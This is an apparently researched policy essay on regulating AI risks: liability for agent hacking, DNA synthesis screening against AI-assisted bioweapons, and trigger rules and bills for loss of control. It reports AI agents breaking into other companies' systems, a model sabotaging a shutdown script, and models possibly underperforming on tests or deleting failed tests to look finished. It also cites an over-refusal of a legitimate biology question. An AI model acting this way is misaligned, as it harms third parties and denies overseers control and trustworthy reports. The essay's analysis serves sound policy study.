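President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that directed federal agencies to counter cyber threats from AI and set up a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, describes it as a pivot towards overseeing the most powerful models. Less than three months earlier, the White House had urged Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI.

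Government testers know things about foreign hackers and vulnerable infrastructure that a developer may not. If they found that a model could break into a common type of power-station controller, they could warn operators before attackers had the model. But the developer could refuse the test. Senator Richard Blumenthal made a similar objection to the voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September, pointing out that the companies could stop being "morally bound".

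Within two weeks of the order, the government moved from voluntary testing to export controls that made Anthropic halt access to two models. Rep. Lieu's office says the reason was the models' hacking capabilities. Congress could create a middle option by requiring tests for models with strong cyber abilities, without requiring a licence to release them. The government would then have evidence before it considered a stop order.

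### Liability for hacking by agents

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims who lost at least $5,000 sue, but it generally covers only intentional intrusions. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that, according to several law firms, no court has decided how to establish intent when an AI program breaks in. On 5 August an appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the Act against Perplexity, an AI company whose agents had covertly entered Amazon customers' accounts. That ruling may not help OpenAI much, because Perplexity's agents were shopping for the account holders, whereas Hugging Face had not invited anyone into its systems.

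Mondaq suggests that a clause in the Act with a recklessness standard could apply to a company that disables a model's safeguards while leaving the model connected to outside networks. But the clause covers someone who intentionally enters a computer without permission and then recklessly causes damage, so the victim would still have to show that somebody meant to enter.

Victims can also sue for negligence, and companies will struggle to escape liability by blaming the software. Dickinson Wright notes that the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. A California law bars developers and users from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Forkast.

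Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes different tests for operators and developers:

- an operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss;
- a developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

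Developers and operators could both face criminal charges as well as civil claims, and federal and state attorneys general could ask courts to stop them. The developer test would fit the July intrusion well, because a company that is testing a model's hacking skills, or has rated them Critical, can hardly deny knowing about them. The test also covers developers that "had reason to know", which weakens their incentive to avoid finding out. The operator test is less clear because software cannot be reckless in the ordinary legal sense. If courts looked instead at how the operator had used the agent, the Australian user would probably escape liability, since he had only asked for a place in a class.

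On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This matters to victims such as Hugging Face, which had not agreed to any terms for OpenAI's test. Contracts can also shift costs between the companies responsible. Dickinson Wright describes one large AI provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause doesn't bind a victim who never signed it, but the provider may use it to make a customer pay. If a deployer worth $2 million causes $10 million in damage and the law lets victims sue only the deployer, the victims lose at least $8 million. A liability law should therefore let them sue a careless developer too.

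Making lawsuits easier isn't enough if victims never find out who attacked them. Suppose a developer's agents cause two $5 million break-ins a year, and a $4 million containment measure would prevent one of them. If every victim recovered its full loss, the measure would save the developer $5 million a year, so the developer would buy it. If only one victim in three learned of the break-in, as in Anthropic's case before the company disclosed it, the measure would save about $1.7 million, and the developer wouldn't buy it. Victims would have to recover at least 80% of their losses on average for liability alone to justify the measure, so the duty to notify them is as important as either bill.

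The developer must also keep evidence of the incident. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve model weights and activity records after certain incidents so that investigators could work out what happened.

### Where the package fails

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, remove its safeguards and run it without identity checks. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, describes a panel where experts warned that liability may also be hard to establish when several parties have modified the model. Tiered access can still give defenders time. If open-weight models trailed the best restricted ones by nine months, defenders would have that long to find and fix flaws before attackers could download the same capabilities. But they would have to repeat the work with each new generation of models, and a wealthy government could build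 its own model without waiting.

Foreign attackers are also hard to punish. The United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020 over NotPetya and other attacks, but none has stood trial there. Agreements between governments may help with criminals whom neither side wants to protect, but they do little when the attacker works for one of those governments. Potential victims of state attackers therefore have to rely mainly on their own defences and on the security of the software they buy.

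Many small losses can go without a legal remedy even when the culprit is a local company. If an AI agent costs 10,000 people $400 each, the total is $4 million, but nobody has lost enough to justify a lawsuit. Courts have disagreed about when victims can combine their losses to reach the $5,000 needed for a federal hacking claim. A regulator or state attorney general could sue on behalf of all the victims. Legislatures should let courts in these cases order compensation as well as an end to the attacks.

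The package also can't compensate everyone after a large enough attack. A White House estimate put the worldwide damage from NotPetya, which did not involve AI, at about $10 billion, ten times the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The drug company Merck spent years fighting its insurers over a NotPetya claim of about $1.4 billion because they argued that the attack was an act of war. An AI-enabled attack ten times as costly as NotPetya could leave even a large developer unable to pay the damages it owed.

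Governments can reduce losses from cyberattacks by requiring infrastructure operators to keep offline backups, have a way to run essential services by hand, and practise recovery. If an attack on a payment system cost $5 billion a day, restoring the system in three days instead of ten would cut the loss from $50 billion to $15 billion, even if nobody identified the attacker.

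## Putting the tools together for AI-assisted biological weapons

No public record shows anyone using AI to carry out a biological attack with mass casualties, so regulators have less evidence than they do for cyberattack. But the evidence is better than it is for loss of control, because an attacker would have to learn laboratory skills and obtain materials, and researchers can study both steps. The losses from an attack could be far larger than any firm could pay.

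### What the laboratory trial found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the most informative experiment so far, a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the production of a virus. Of these, 76 could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

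Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed the core sequence of tasks (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 who also had AI (5.2%). Because so few people finished, the researchers later pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but they put the probability of at least some benefit at about 86%. The AI group also got further through most of the intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

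### What a null result on older models shows

The trial doesn't show that AI was useless. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

It does count against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025. Subject experts and people with strong forecasting records had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the sequence. At 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have completed it, but only four did.

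The result is much weaker evidence about newer models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. The original records suggested that 56 people in the AI group had planned one of the tasks correctly but only 12 of them had completed it, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan, which raises the success rate among people with a workable plan from 21% to about 41%. Some of the bad plans came from the models, and models released in 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

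A later trial could therefore find a larger effect, but better advice might only get novices as far as the next step they cannot do. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that even professional researchers get less help from AI in the laboratory than with the rest of their work.

The trial's results are also hard to apply to a real attack. Participants were given an equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials, as an attacker would. But they were novices working alone for eight weeks, and a trained biologist with more time might gain more from the same model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

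### Test scores, company decisions and forecasts

Models do much better in written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices using AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55–61% on their own. The novices using AI scored about half as much as the models alone, even though the test involved no laboratory work.

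A developer's decision that a model has reached a danger threshold is a judgment, unlike the scores and the trial, which are measurements. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 said only that they could no longer rule out serious help to novices, which is not an estimate of how much a model helps. Developers have continued to take precautions in 2026. Anthropic tells users of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, in a notice that the model has stronger safeguards because it is more capable. Outsiders have begun to check such judgments. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also wrote the virology test, reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. SecureBio describes the review as the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

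Forecasts of an attack are also judgments, even when they are numerical. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if AI models matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which they now appear to do. The experts thought mandatory DNA screening and stronger safeguards on models would together bring the figure back to about 0.4%. Nobody can check these estimates against past cases, and forecasters clearly overestimated AI's effect in the one trial with available results. A regulator could reasonably use the survey to see which precautions experts trust, but should be wary of treating the 1.5% as a measurement in a cost calculation.

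### Why a physical chokepoint changes the choice of tool

An attacker might get advice from any of dozens of models, or from a textbook, but would need physical material to turn that advice into a weapon. For many pathogens, one way to get this material is to order synthetic DNA from companies that make it to a customer's design. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes these companies as one of the few chokepoints between knowing about biology and being able to use it.

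In DNA synthesis screening, the supplier compares each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. It then fills, delays or rejects the order.

A regulator that controls this step doesn't have to know which model the attacker used, or whether AI made any difference. It can also set a performance standard, which is hard to do for AI models. An inspector can place test orders and count how many a supplier wrongly fills. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) propose such a target for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, under which 90% of suppliers would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio, helped to fund the laboratory trial.

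Some duties can also be prescriptive, such as verifying each customer's identity and keeping records. The list of dangerous sequences is the main part that has to stay flexible, because biologists keep learning what makes a pathogen harmful.

### Who has to check DNA orders

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on DNA screening, replacing a 2024 framework. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must check customers, screen orders with software that the US standards institute (NIST) has verified, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop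 synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New machines will have to refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked.

A researcher who breaks the rules could lose funding at once and be barred from federal money for up to five years. The policy takes effect in stages and applies in full from October 2027.

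| Buyers | Position in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| US, with federal life-science funding | Binding, in stages until October 2027 | Machines already in use |
| US, all others | Voluntary; bills pending in Congress | Private laboratories, companies and individuals |
| UK | Government guidance from October 2024, voluntary | A supplier can decline to follow it |
| EU | Binding rules proposed by the Commission in December 2025 | No duty until the Parliament and Council adopt them |

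Many suppliers already screen every customer voluntarily. Jason Gammack, an executive at one of them, calls this "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it can win business from one that doesn't. Careful suppliers therefore have a commercial reason, as well as a public-spirited one, to want the law to require their rivals to screen too.

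Congress could close the gap for private buyers. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes S. 3741, which would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening by gene synthesis providers generally. H.R. 10197 is a companion effort in the House. Both bills lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them, and NTI wants the next Congress to combine them. A statute would be harder to undo than the November policy, which a future president could revise.

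### Screening compared with safeguards at the model

An AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous questions, give only vetted scientists access to sensitive biology functions, or decide not to release a model at all. These safeguards can stop an attacker earlier than DNA screening can, and they also apply to attackers who don't need to order DNA. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University on the November policy. Gronvall points out that there are many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch.

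Refusals burden everyone who asks about biology, including doctors and vaccine researchers. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about a method for detecting infections in patients' samples. Four open-weight models answered it, and an expert graded the best answers at 85%. With only one question and one judge, this is weak evidence of how often such refusals happen, but it shows how a safeguard can inconvenience a legitimate user while leaving the same kind of help available elsewhere.

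DNA screening burdens only people who order genetic material, a much smaller group, and covers them whichever model they used. Neither tool is enough alone. If model safeguards stopped 60% of would-be attackers and screening stopped 60% of the rest, 16% would get past both. If all the attackers switched to an open-weight model without safeguards, the share getting through would rise to 40%, and without screening it would be 100%.

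The case for refusals also depends more than the case for screening on disputed evidence about how much AI helps novices. If later trials found that it gives them almost no help, many of the refusals would have been a waste, but screening would still be useful against people who had learned the same things from books.

### Why liability deters little

A victim would have to prove where an outbreak came from, which has always been difficult. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes how British personnel at Fort Pitt tried to infect Indigenous people with smallpox in 1763. Their letters show their intent, but historians still cannot say whether they caused the outbreaks that followed. A recent event on tracing biological attacks, summarised by Homeland Security Newswire, concluded that the United States is still not fully ready to identify who is responsible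 for the next attack.

Even if investigators found the attacker, they would still have to find out which model the attacker had used. Suppose they have a 50% chance of identifying the attacker and a 50% chance of then identifying the model, and that a court would then have a 20% chance of holding its developer liable. The developer would be held liable for only 5% of attacks. If an attack cost $1 trillion and the developer was worth $50 billion, it could pay no more than $50 billion when held liable, so it would expect to pay an average of $2.5 billion per attack, or 0.25% of the harm.

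DNA suppliers are usually much smaller than AI developers, so damages would deter them even less. Penalties for skipping a check work better because a regulator can impose them after a supplier fails a test order, when nobody has been hurt and the supplier can still pay. The eight-year records would also help investigators trace an attack.

### A rule worth having without AI

Concern about DNA orders predates today's AI models. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* recounts that a Guardian reporter obtained part of the smallpox genome by post in 2006. The US Department of Health and Human Services followed with voluntary guidance, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010). The anthrax letters of 2001 had already killed five people, and cleaning the contaminated postal buildings cost more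 than $200 million.

A simple breakeven analysis shows why this history matters. Suppose an epidemic that kills 100,000 people costs $1 trillion, and DNA screening and model safeguards each cost $200 million a year. Suppose also that screening prevents 10% of all attacks, while model safeguards prevent 10% of the attacks that AI adds. The table uses the two annual probabilities from the expert survey.

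| | AI adds nothing (0.3% a year) | AI raises the risk (1.5% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Gain of $100 million a year | Gain of $1.3 billion a year |
| Model safeguards | Loss of $200 million a year | Gain of $1 billion a year |

A legislator who doesn't know which column is right can still support screening, and people who disagree about AI risk can agree on the rule. This conclusion depends on the 0.3% figure, which is a judgment. If the figure were below 0.2%, screening would be worth its cost only if AI added to the risk.

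An open letter of 3 June 2026 called for mandatory screening of DNA orders and recordkeeping (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* lists Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who lead three of the largest AI developers, among the signatories. DNA suppliers would bear most of the cost, which gives AI developers an interest in this solution and may explain some of its unusual support. The three leaders' support is therefore weak evidence that screening makes safeguards on their own models less necessary.

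### Burdens on research and the case for voluntary rules

Screening can slow legitimate science. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the November policy but expects it to create a lot of work for biosafety officers. Universities may also be stricter than the policy requires, because one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Monrad and colleagues include cheap and easy access for legitimate customers among their goals. A regulator could measure this by publishing how long suppliers take to clear orders they flagged by mistake.

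*Double-Edged DNA*, an older article in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that binding regulations are slow to write and hard to change, so voluntary guidelines suit a fast-moving technology better. Events in 2026 partly support this argument. In October, Ram (2026) complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that suppliers were about to face a broader test of which sequences were dangerous, without the guidance the government had promised. The November policy makes NIST responsible for keeping the standards current, but only if it has the money. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the funding is assured.

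AI may make it more important to keep screening software up to date. In October 2025, a study in *Science* found that some AI-redesigned sequences could get past the software in computer tests. Companies issued fixes before the paper appeared. Screening depends less than model safeguards on evidence about AI, but a regulator still has to follow what AI can do.

### Evasion through other suppliers

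An attacker could look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders, perhaps abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, and suggests putting screening on the agenda of US–China talks on AI. Border checks are a weak substitute for screening. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that US agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

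In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers, even without a treaty. She also warns that the regulated industry could gain too much influence over the rules. For example, large suppliers might favour certification that small competitors cannot afford.

Partial coverage still has some value, provided attackers can't tell which suppliers are lax. If 80% of suppliers screen well and an attacker has to choose blindly, there is an 80% chance that the first order will be screened well. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies and public disclosures to preserve that uncertainty.

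### What to do about open-weight models

A developer can't recall model weights once people have downloaded them. The most important decision about an open-weight model therefore comes before release, when perhaps nobody knows how much the model would help an attacker.

A government could reduce that uncertainty by paying for regular repeats of the laboratory trial with current models. Each trial would need more than 300 people per group, about four times as many as in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate. A rule could then require stronger safeguards, or a review before anyone published a model's weights, once the benefit to novices passed a stated level. The 2025 trial took eight weeks, and its results became public about six months later. Developers released several new models in that time, so the rule would also need a faster trigger, such as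 a sharp rise in written test scores, that applied until the laboratory results were ready.

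## Putting the tools together for loss of human control

AI agents have already acted outside their developers' control, though only briefly. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did so in the intrusions of 2026. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that one of Meta's models also hacked another company, after a mistake in a test's settings gave it internet access. The developers were still running these systems and could switch them off. There has not yet been a lasting loss of control, in which people cannot stop a system and it goes on to kill or disempower much of humanity. The evidence for that danger comes from theory and from extrapolating trends and test results.

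### Why a small failure might become a lasting one

The argument for the larger risk starts with training. Developers reward an AI system for results that look good, so they can't choose its goals directly or reliably check which goals it has learned. A system with a slightly wrong goal might behave well for years because it couldn't do anything else. Almost any goal would also give it a reason to avoid being switched off. If it became better than people at hacking, persuasion and research, it might copy itself to computers its developer couldn't reach. If earlier tests hadn't revealed the problem, the developer might be unable to fix it by then.

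In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2024) gives two reasons to expect large-scale risks from AI to grow. First, more capable models aren't necessarily more trustworthy, and one study he cites found that more powerful models were more likely to reinforce users' views. Second, people are increasingly willing to use AI where mistakes could do serious harm.

Experiments on shutdown give the argument some support. In May 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, although it had been instructed to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the sabotage stopped once the instructions made clear that shutting down mattered more than finishing the task. Ambiguous instructions may therefore explain the result better than any drive to survive, but a system that blocks shutdown because of a misunderstanding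 is still hard to turn off.

### The sceptical case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of such a catastrophe, and they set out a detailed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. A company starts new software on small tasks and extends its authority as it proves reliable, rather than letting it run a power station because it scored well in a test. A system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to endanger humanity would probably fail at much smaller jobs first, and people would restrict it. They also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to correct mistakes.

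Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from unforeseen failures. Governments can strengthen ordinary computer security, collect incident reports and keep a variety of developers in business. Narayanan and Kapoor object to confining powerful models to a few firms, because that would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on the same systems. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, such restrictions would do damage without preventing a catastrophe.

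The intrusions of 2026 partly fit this view, since the damage was limited and developers could learn from it. But the agents used access that nobody had given them, so it isn't enough for companies to limit the authority they grant. Resilience also requires society to survive the first serious failure in good enough condition to learn from it. People who fear a lasting loss of control doubt that it would.

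### How far experts disagree

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A separate group of respondents gave a median of 10% for the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so the numbers are rough impressions that probably depend on the wording.

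The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an attempt to bring the two sides together, in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discussed the subject for eight weeks. The discussion hardly narrowed the gap. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, while the sceptics' was 0.12%. The groups were much closer on a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, at 40% and 30% respectively. Much of their dispute was therefore about how quickly such outcomes might arrive.

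This gap matters less for cheap rules than for expensive ones. Spread over 77 years, the sceptics' estimate is about 0.0016% a year and the worried group's about 0.29%. If the loss were $1,000 trillion, more than eight years of world output, the expected annual loss would be $16 billion on the sceptics' estimate and $2.9 trillion on the worried group's. An audit rule costing $200 million a year would satisfy the sceptics if it cut the risk by 1.25%. Even if a ban costing $50 billion a year removed the whole risk, it would cost more than it saved on the sceptics' estimate, but far less than it saved on the worried group's. The two sides could agree on the audits, provided both believed audits reduced the risk at all.

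### What the small failures add

Suppose someone put the chance of a lasting loss of control at 1% before the intrusions of 2026. If careless testing would cause such intrusions whether or not a catastrophe was coming, the estimate should stay at 1%. If the intrusions were three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, it should rise to about 3%. Anyone who thinks the intrusions will lead to the larger harm has to make five further assumptions:

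- The intrusions came from something about how developers train AI systems, such as a tendency to pursue a task beyond its limits, and not just from mistakes in setting up tests.
- That tendency will persist as systems become more capable.
- Future systems will be able to keep running after their developers try to stop them, which would require computing power and a way to avoid detection.
- Developers and defenders won't learn enough from the small failures to prevent a large one.
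- A system that nobody could stop would do catastrophic harm.

Moderate disagreements about each assumption add up to a very large disagreement about the result. Someone who thinks each one is 72% likely, given those before it, gets a 19% chance of catastrophe. At 26% each, the chance is about 0.12%. These results are close to the medians of the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, though the participants didn't necessarily reason this way.

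Small failures could even reduce the larger risk if they led developers to improve containment. A regulator should therefore look at what changed after each incident as well as how many occurred.

### Tools that fail and tools that remain

Compensation can't deter the worst losses of control, because no developer could pay for them. Performance standards and licences both need a validated measure of whether a system will stay under control, and nobody has one.

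Regulators can still gather evidence, require developers to manage the risk, write trigger rules and prohibit particular activities. Evidence is most useful when it tests one of the five assumptions. For example, a government laboratory could check whether a system can copy itself to another computer and pay for its own computing power. Developers could also report escape attempts that their safeguards stopped.

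Management duties can start now because they don't depend on an accurate estimate of the risk. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for new containment language in the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Such language could require a developer to test its containment before putting an agent inside. This would be worthwhile even if the sceptics are right, because it would also prevent ordinary break-ins.

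### Building the capacity to regulate first

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid overregulating AI for now and spend heavily on their ability to regulate it later. They want strong institutions with flexible legal powers and good information about AI. Their case rests on four assumptions:

- AI may transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and could do so within ten years.
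- Nobody knows what abilities, risks and benefits it will bring.
- Governments will inevitably have to oversee a technology with such large military uses.
- The necessary institutions take years to build.

They reject a strict precautionary principle, partly because authoritarian states would probably continue AI research if democracies stopped, and partly because AI might help prevent other catastrophes, such as a pandemic. They also doubt that regulators can predict what rules a new technology will need. For example, Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to regulate home taping, but the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately.

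Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on preparation. They argue that a 5% chance of improving the most important transition in history justifies a measure, even if it has a 95% chance of achieving nothing. Like other calculations involving enormous losses, this one justifies almost any proposal, so it doesn't help a government decide how to use its scarce experts. Still, if the fears prove unfounded, preparation will have wasted public money but won't have deprived people of useful technology.

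Kolt also wants governments to prepare, but he has more faith in anticipation. He defines algorithmic black swans as extreme harms to society that come from the widespread use of unsafe AI and are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. His five principles for dealing with them are anticipation, diversification, scalability, experimentation and recalibrating risk. Regulators can't write a specific rule for a harm they haven't predicted, so his approach also requires them to have general skills and powers.

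An agency with good laboratories and wide powers may still act too late, especially if the president or the industry opposes it. A legislature can reduce that danger by deciding in advance what evidence will require action.

### How to write a trigger rule

A trigger rule has five parts: an observable event, someone to measure it, a duty it triggers, a time limit for complying and a way for the duty to lapse. The example below concerns AI systems that do AI research. Winter and Bullock call it recursive self-improvement when each system helps develop a more capable one, and warn that this could speed up progress dramatically. People would then have less time to notice a problem before the next system arrived.

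| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | A developer's agents complete at least 20 of 40 AI research tasks without help, each a week's work for a skilled researcher |
| Who measures it | A government testing institute, every three months, using tasks the developer hasn't seen and the developer's strongest internal model |
| Duty | A qualified employee must approve each training run that agents propose, and the developer must give the government a containment plan |
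| Time allowed | One day to start the approvals and 30 days to submit the plan |
| Lapse | After a retest on 40 new tasks with a score below 20, or after 12 months unless the regulator renews the duty with written reasons |

The event that triggers the duty has to be something two honest observers would agree on. A score of 20 is harder to dispute than "dangerous autonomy," which would lead to a lawsuit over its meaning. The developer shouldn't do the measuring, because it gains from a low score. The developer should be able to prepare for the duty, and a more burdensome duty should require stronger evidence.

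The time limit depends on how quickly the danger could grow. If the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 70% between quarterly tests. The rule also needs an expiry date because regulations are often hard to change once they exist, as Winter and Bullock point out.

### A false alarm and a missed alarm

Suppose Cedar, the largest of the invented developers, has a model whose agents can complete 40% of such tasks on average. That is below the intended limit of 50%, but the agents have about a 13% chance of completing at least 20 of the 40 by luck. If they do, Cedar has to start the approvals. A retest a month later would probably clear the company, and the chance of two lucky results in a row is under 2%. If the approvals cost $10 million a month in slower research, the false alarm costs Cedar about $10 million.

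A more capable model that can complete 60% of the tasks has about a 7% chance of scoring below 20. If it did, Cedar could use it for three more months without the extra approvals. Lowering the threshold to 17 would cut the chance of missing such a model to under 1%, but would raise the chance of a false alarm about the weaker model to 43%. A legislature might accept that risk of a false alarm for a duty costing $10 million a month, but not for one that stopped all of Cedar's research.

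An alarm could be missed for reasons other than chance. Cedar could triple the speed of its research without reaching the threshold if its agents did badly at week-long tasks but ran thousands of short experiments a day, with staff choosing the most promising. A model might also detect the test and perform badly on purpose. The rule could reduce both problems by adding a trigger based on Cedar's records, such as agents designing and evaluating more than half of the company's experiments without a person's approval.

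Some critics think any trigger could come too late. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". His objection is strong against triggers that require a disaster or an escape, but weaker against a test of research ability, which can trigger a duty before any system causes harm.

### Why voluntary triggers are weak

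In 2023 Anthropic adopted a voluntary trigger, promising to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards didn't keep up with their capabilities. It dropped this pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

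Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that the capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected, because tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one. It also said that governments had been slow to act and that no single company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards.

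These are reasonable arguments, and they apply to almost any voluntary trigger. With sales of about $20 billion a year, Cedar could lose up to $5 billion if it withdrew its products for three months. If it were one of four equally risky developers, its absence would remove at most a quarter of the danger, and less if its customers moved to the other three. Cedar would also judge for itself whether the trigger had occurred, and could rewrite the promise when keeping it became expensive. California's SB 53 wouldn't prevent that rewrite, because it lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

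A legal trigger would bind all four developers and let someone other than the developers do the measuring, but it wouldn't bind developers abroad. Representative Greg Casar told reporters that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). They are applying Anthropic's argument to countries, and it is a better argument against a long pause than against keeping records or testing containment, which would delay American developers much less.

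### What the bills treat as loss of control

Congress has several proposals that address loss of control more directly than most existing law. They start from very different definitions.

| Proposal | What it applies to | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Incidents such as a system resisting shutdown or pursuing an unintended goal | A report within 15 days and possibly a shutdown order |
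| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Systems that exceed human abilities in most domains or could disempower humanity | Prohibition, with prison terms of up to 20 years |
| FRONTIER Act, reported revision | AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement | Disclosure and audits |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July (Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop a system from answering or shut it down. Birch, the invented developer that uses its powerful model internally and sells little,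 would be exempt.

Lieu's office describes a power to stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but under the text, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. A worrying test result wouldn't be enough, but the Secretary wouldn't have to wait for deaths, because a covered incident includes sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction or hiding an action from a monitoring system.

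The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which OpenAI's agent left in July 2026. But it doesn't define other structured testing, so OpenAI could argue that the whole intrusion was exempt. Congress could close this gap by ending the exemption as soon as a system reaches a computer outside the test.

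A covered incident also includes any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. The bill sets no minimum harm for such a scenario. A programming agent that deletes a failed test to make its work look finished arguably qualifies. If Cedar's agents performed 500 million tasks a day and this happened in one of every million, the company would have to report 500 incidents a day. Regulators would also find it hard to prove what goal a system was pursuing. The narrower examples, such as a system obtaining its own weights without authorisation, would be easier to enforce because access records would show it.

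A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and could also go to a federal appeals court, apparently without waiting for the Secretary's answer. An order would still not reach copies on computers the company didn't control.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

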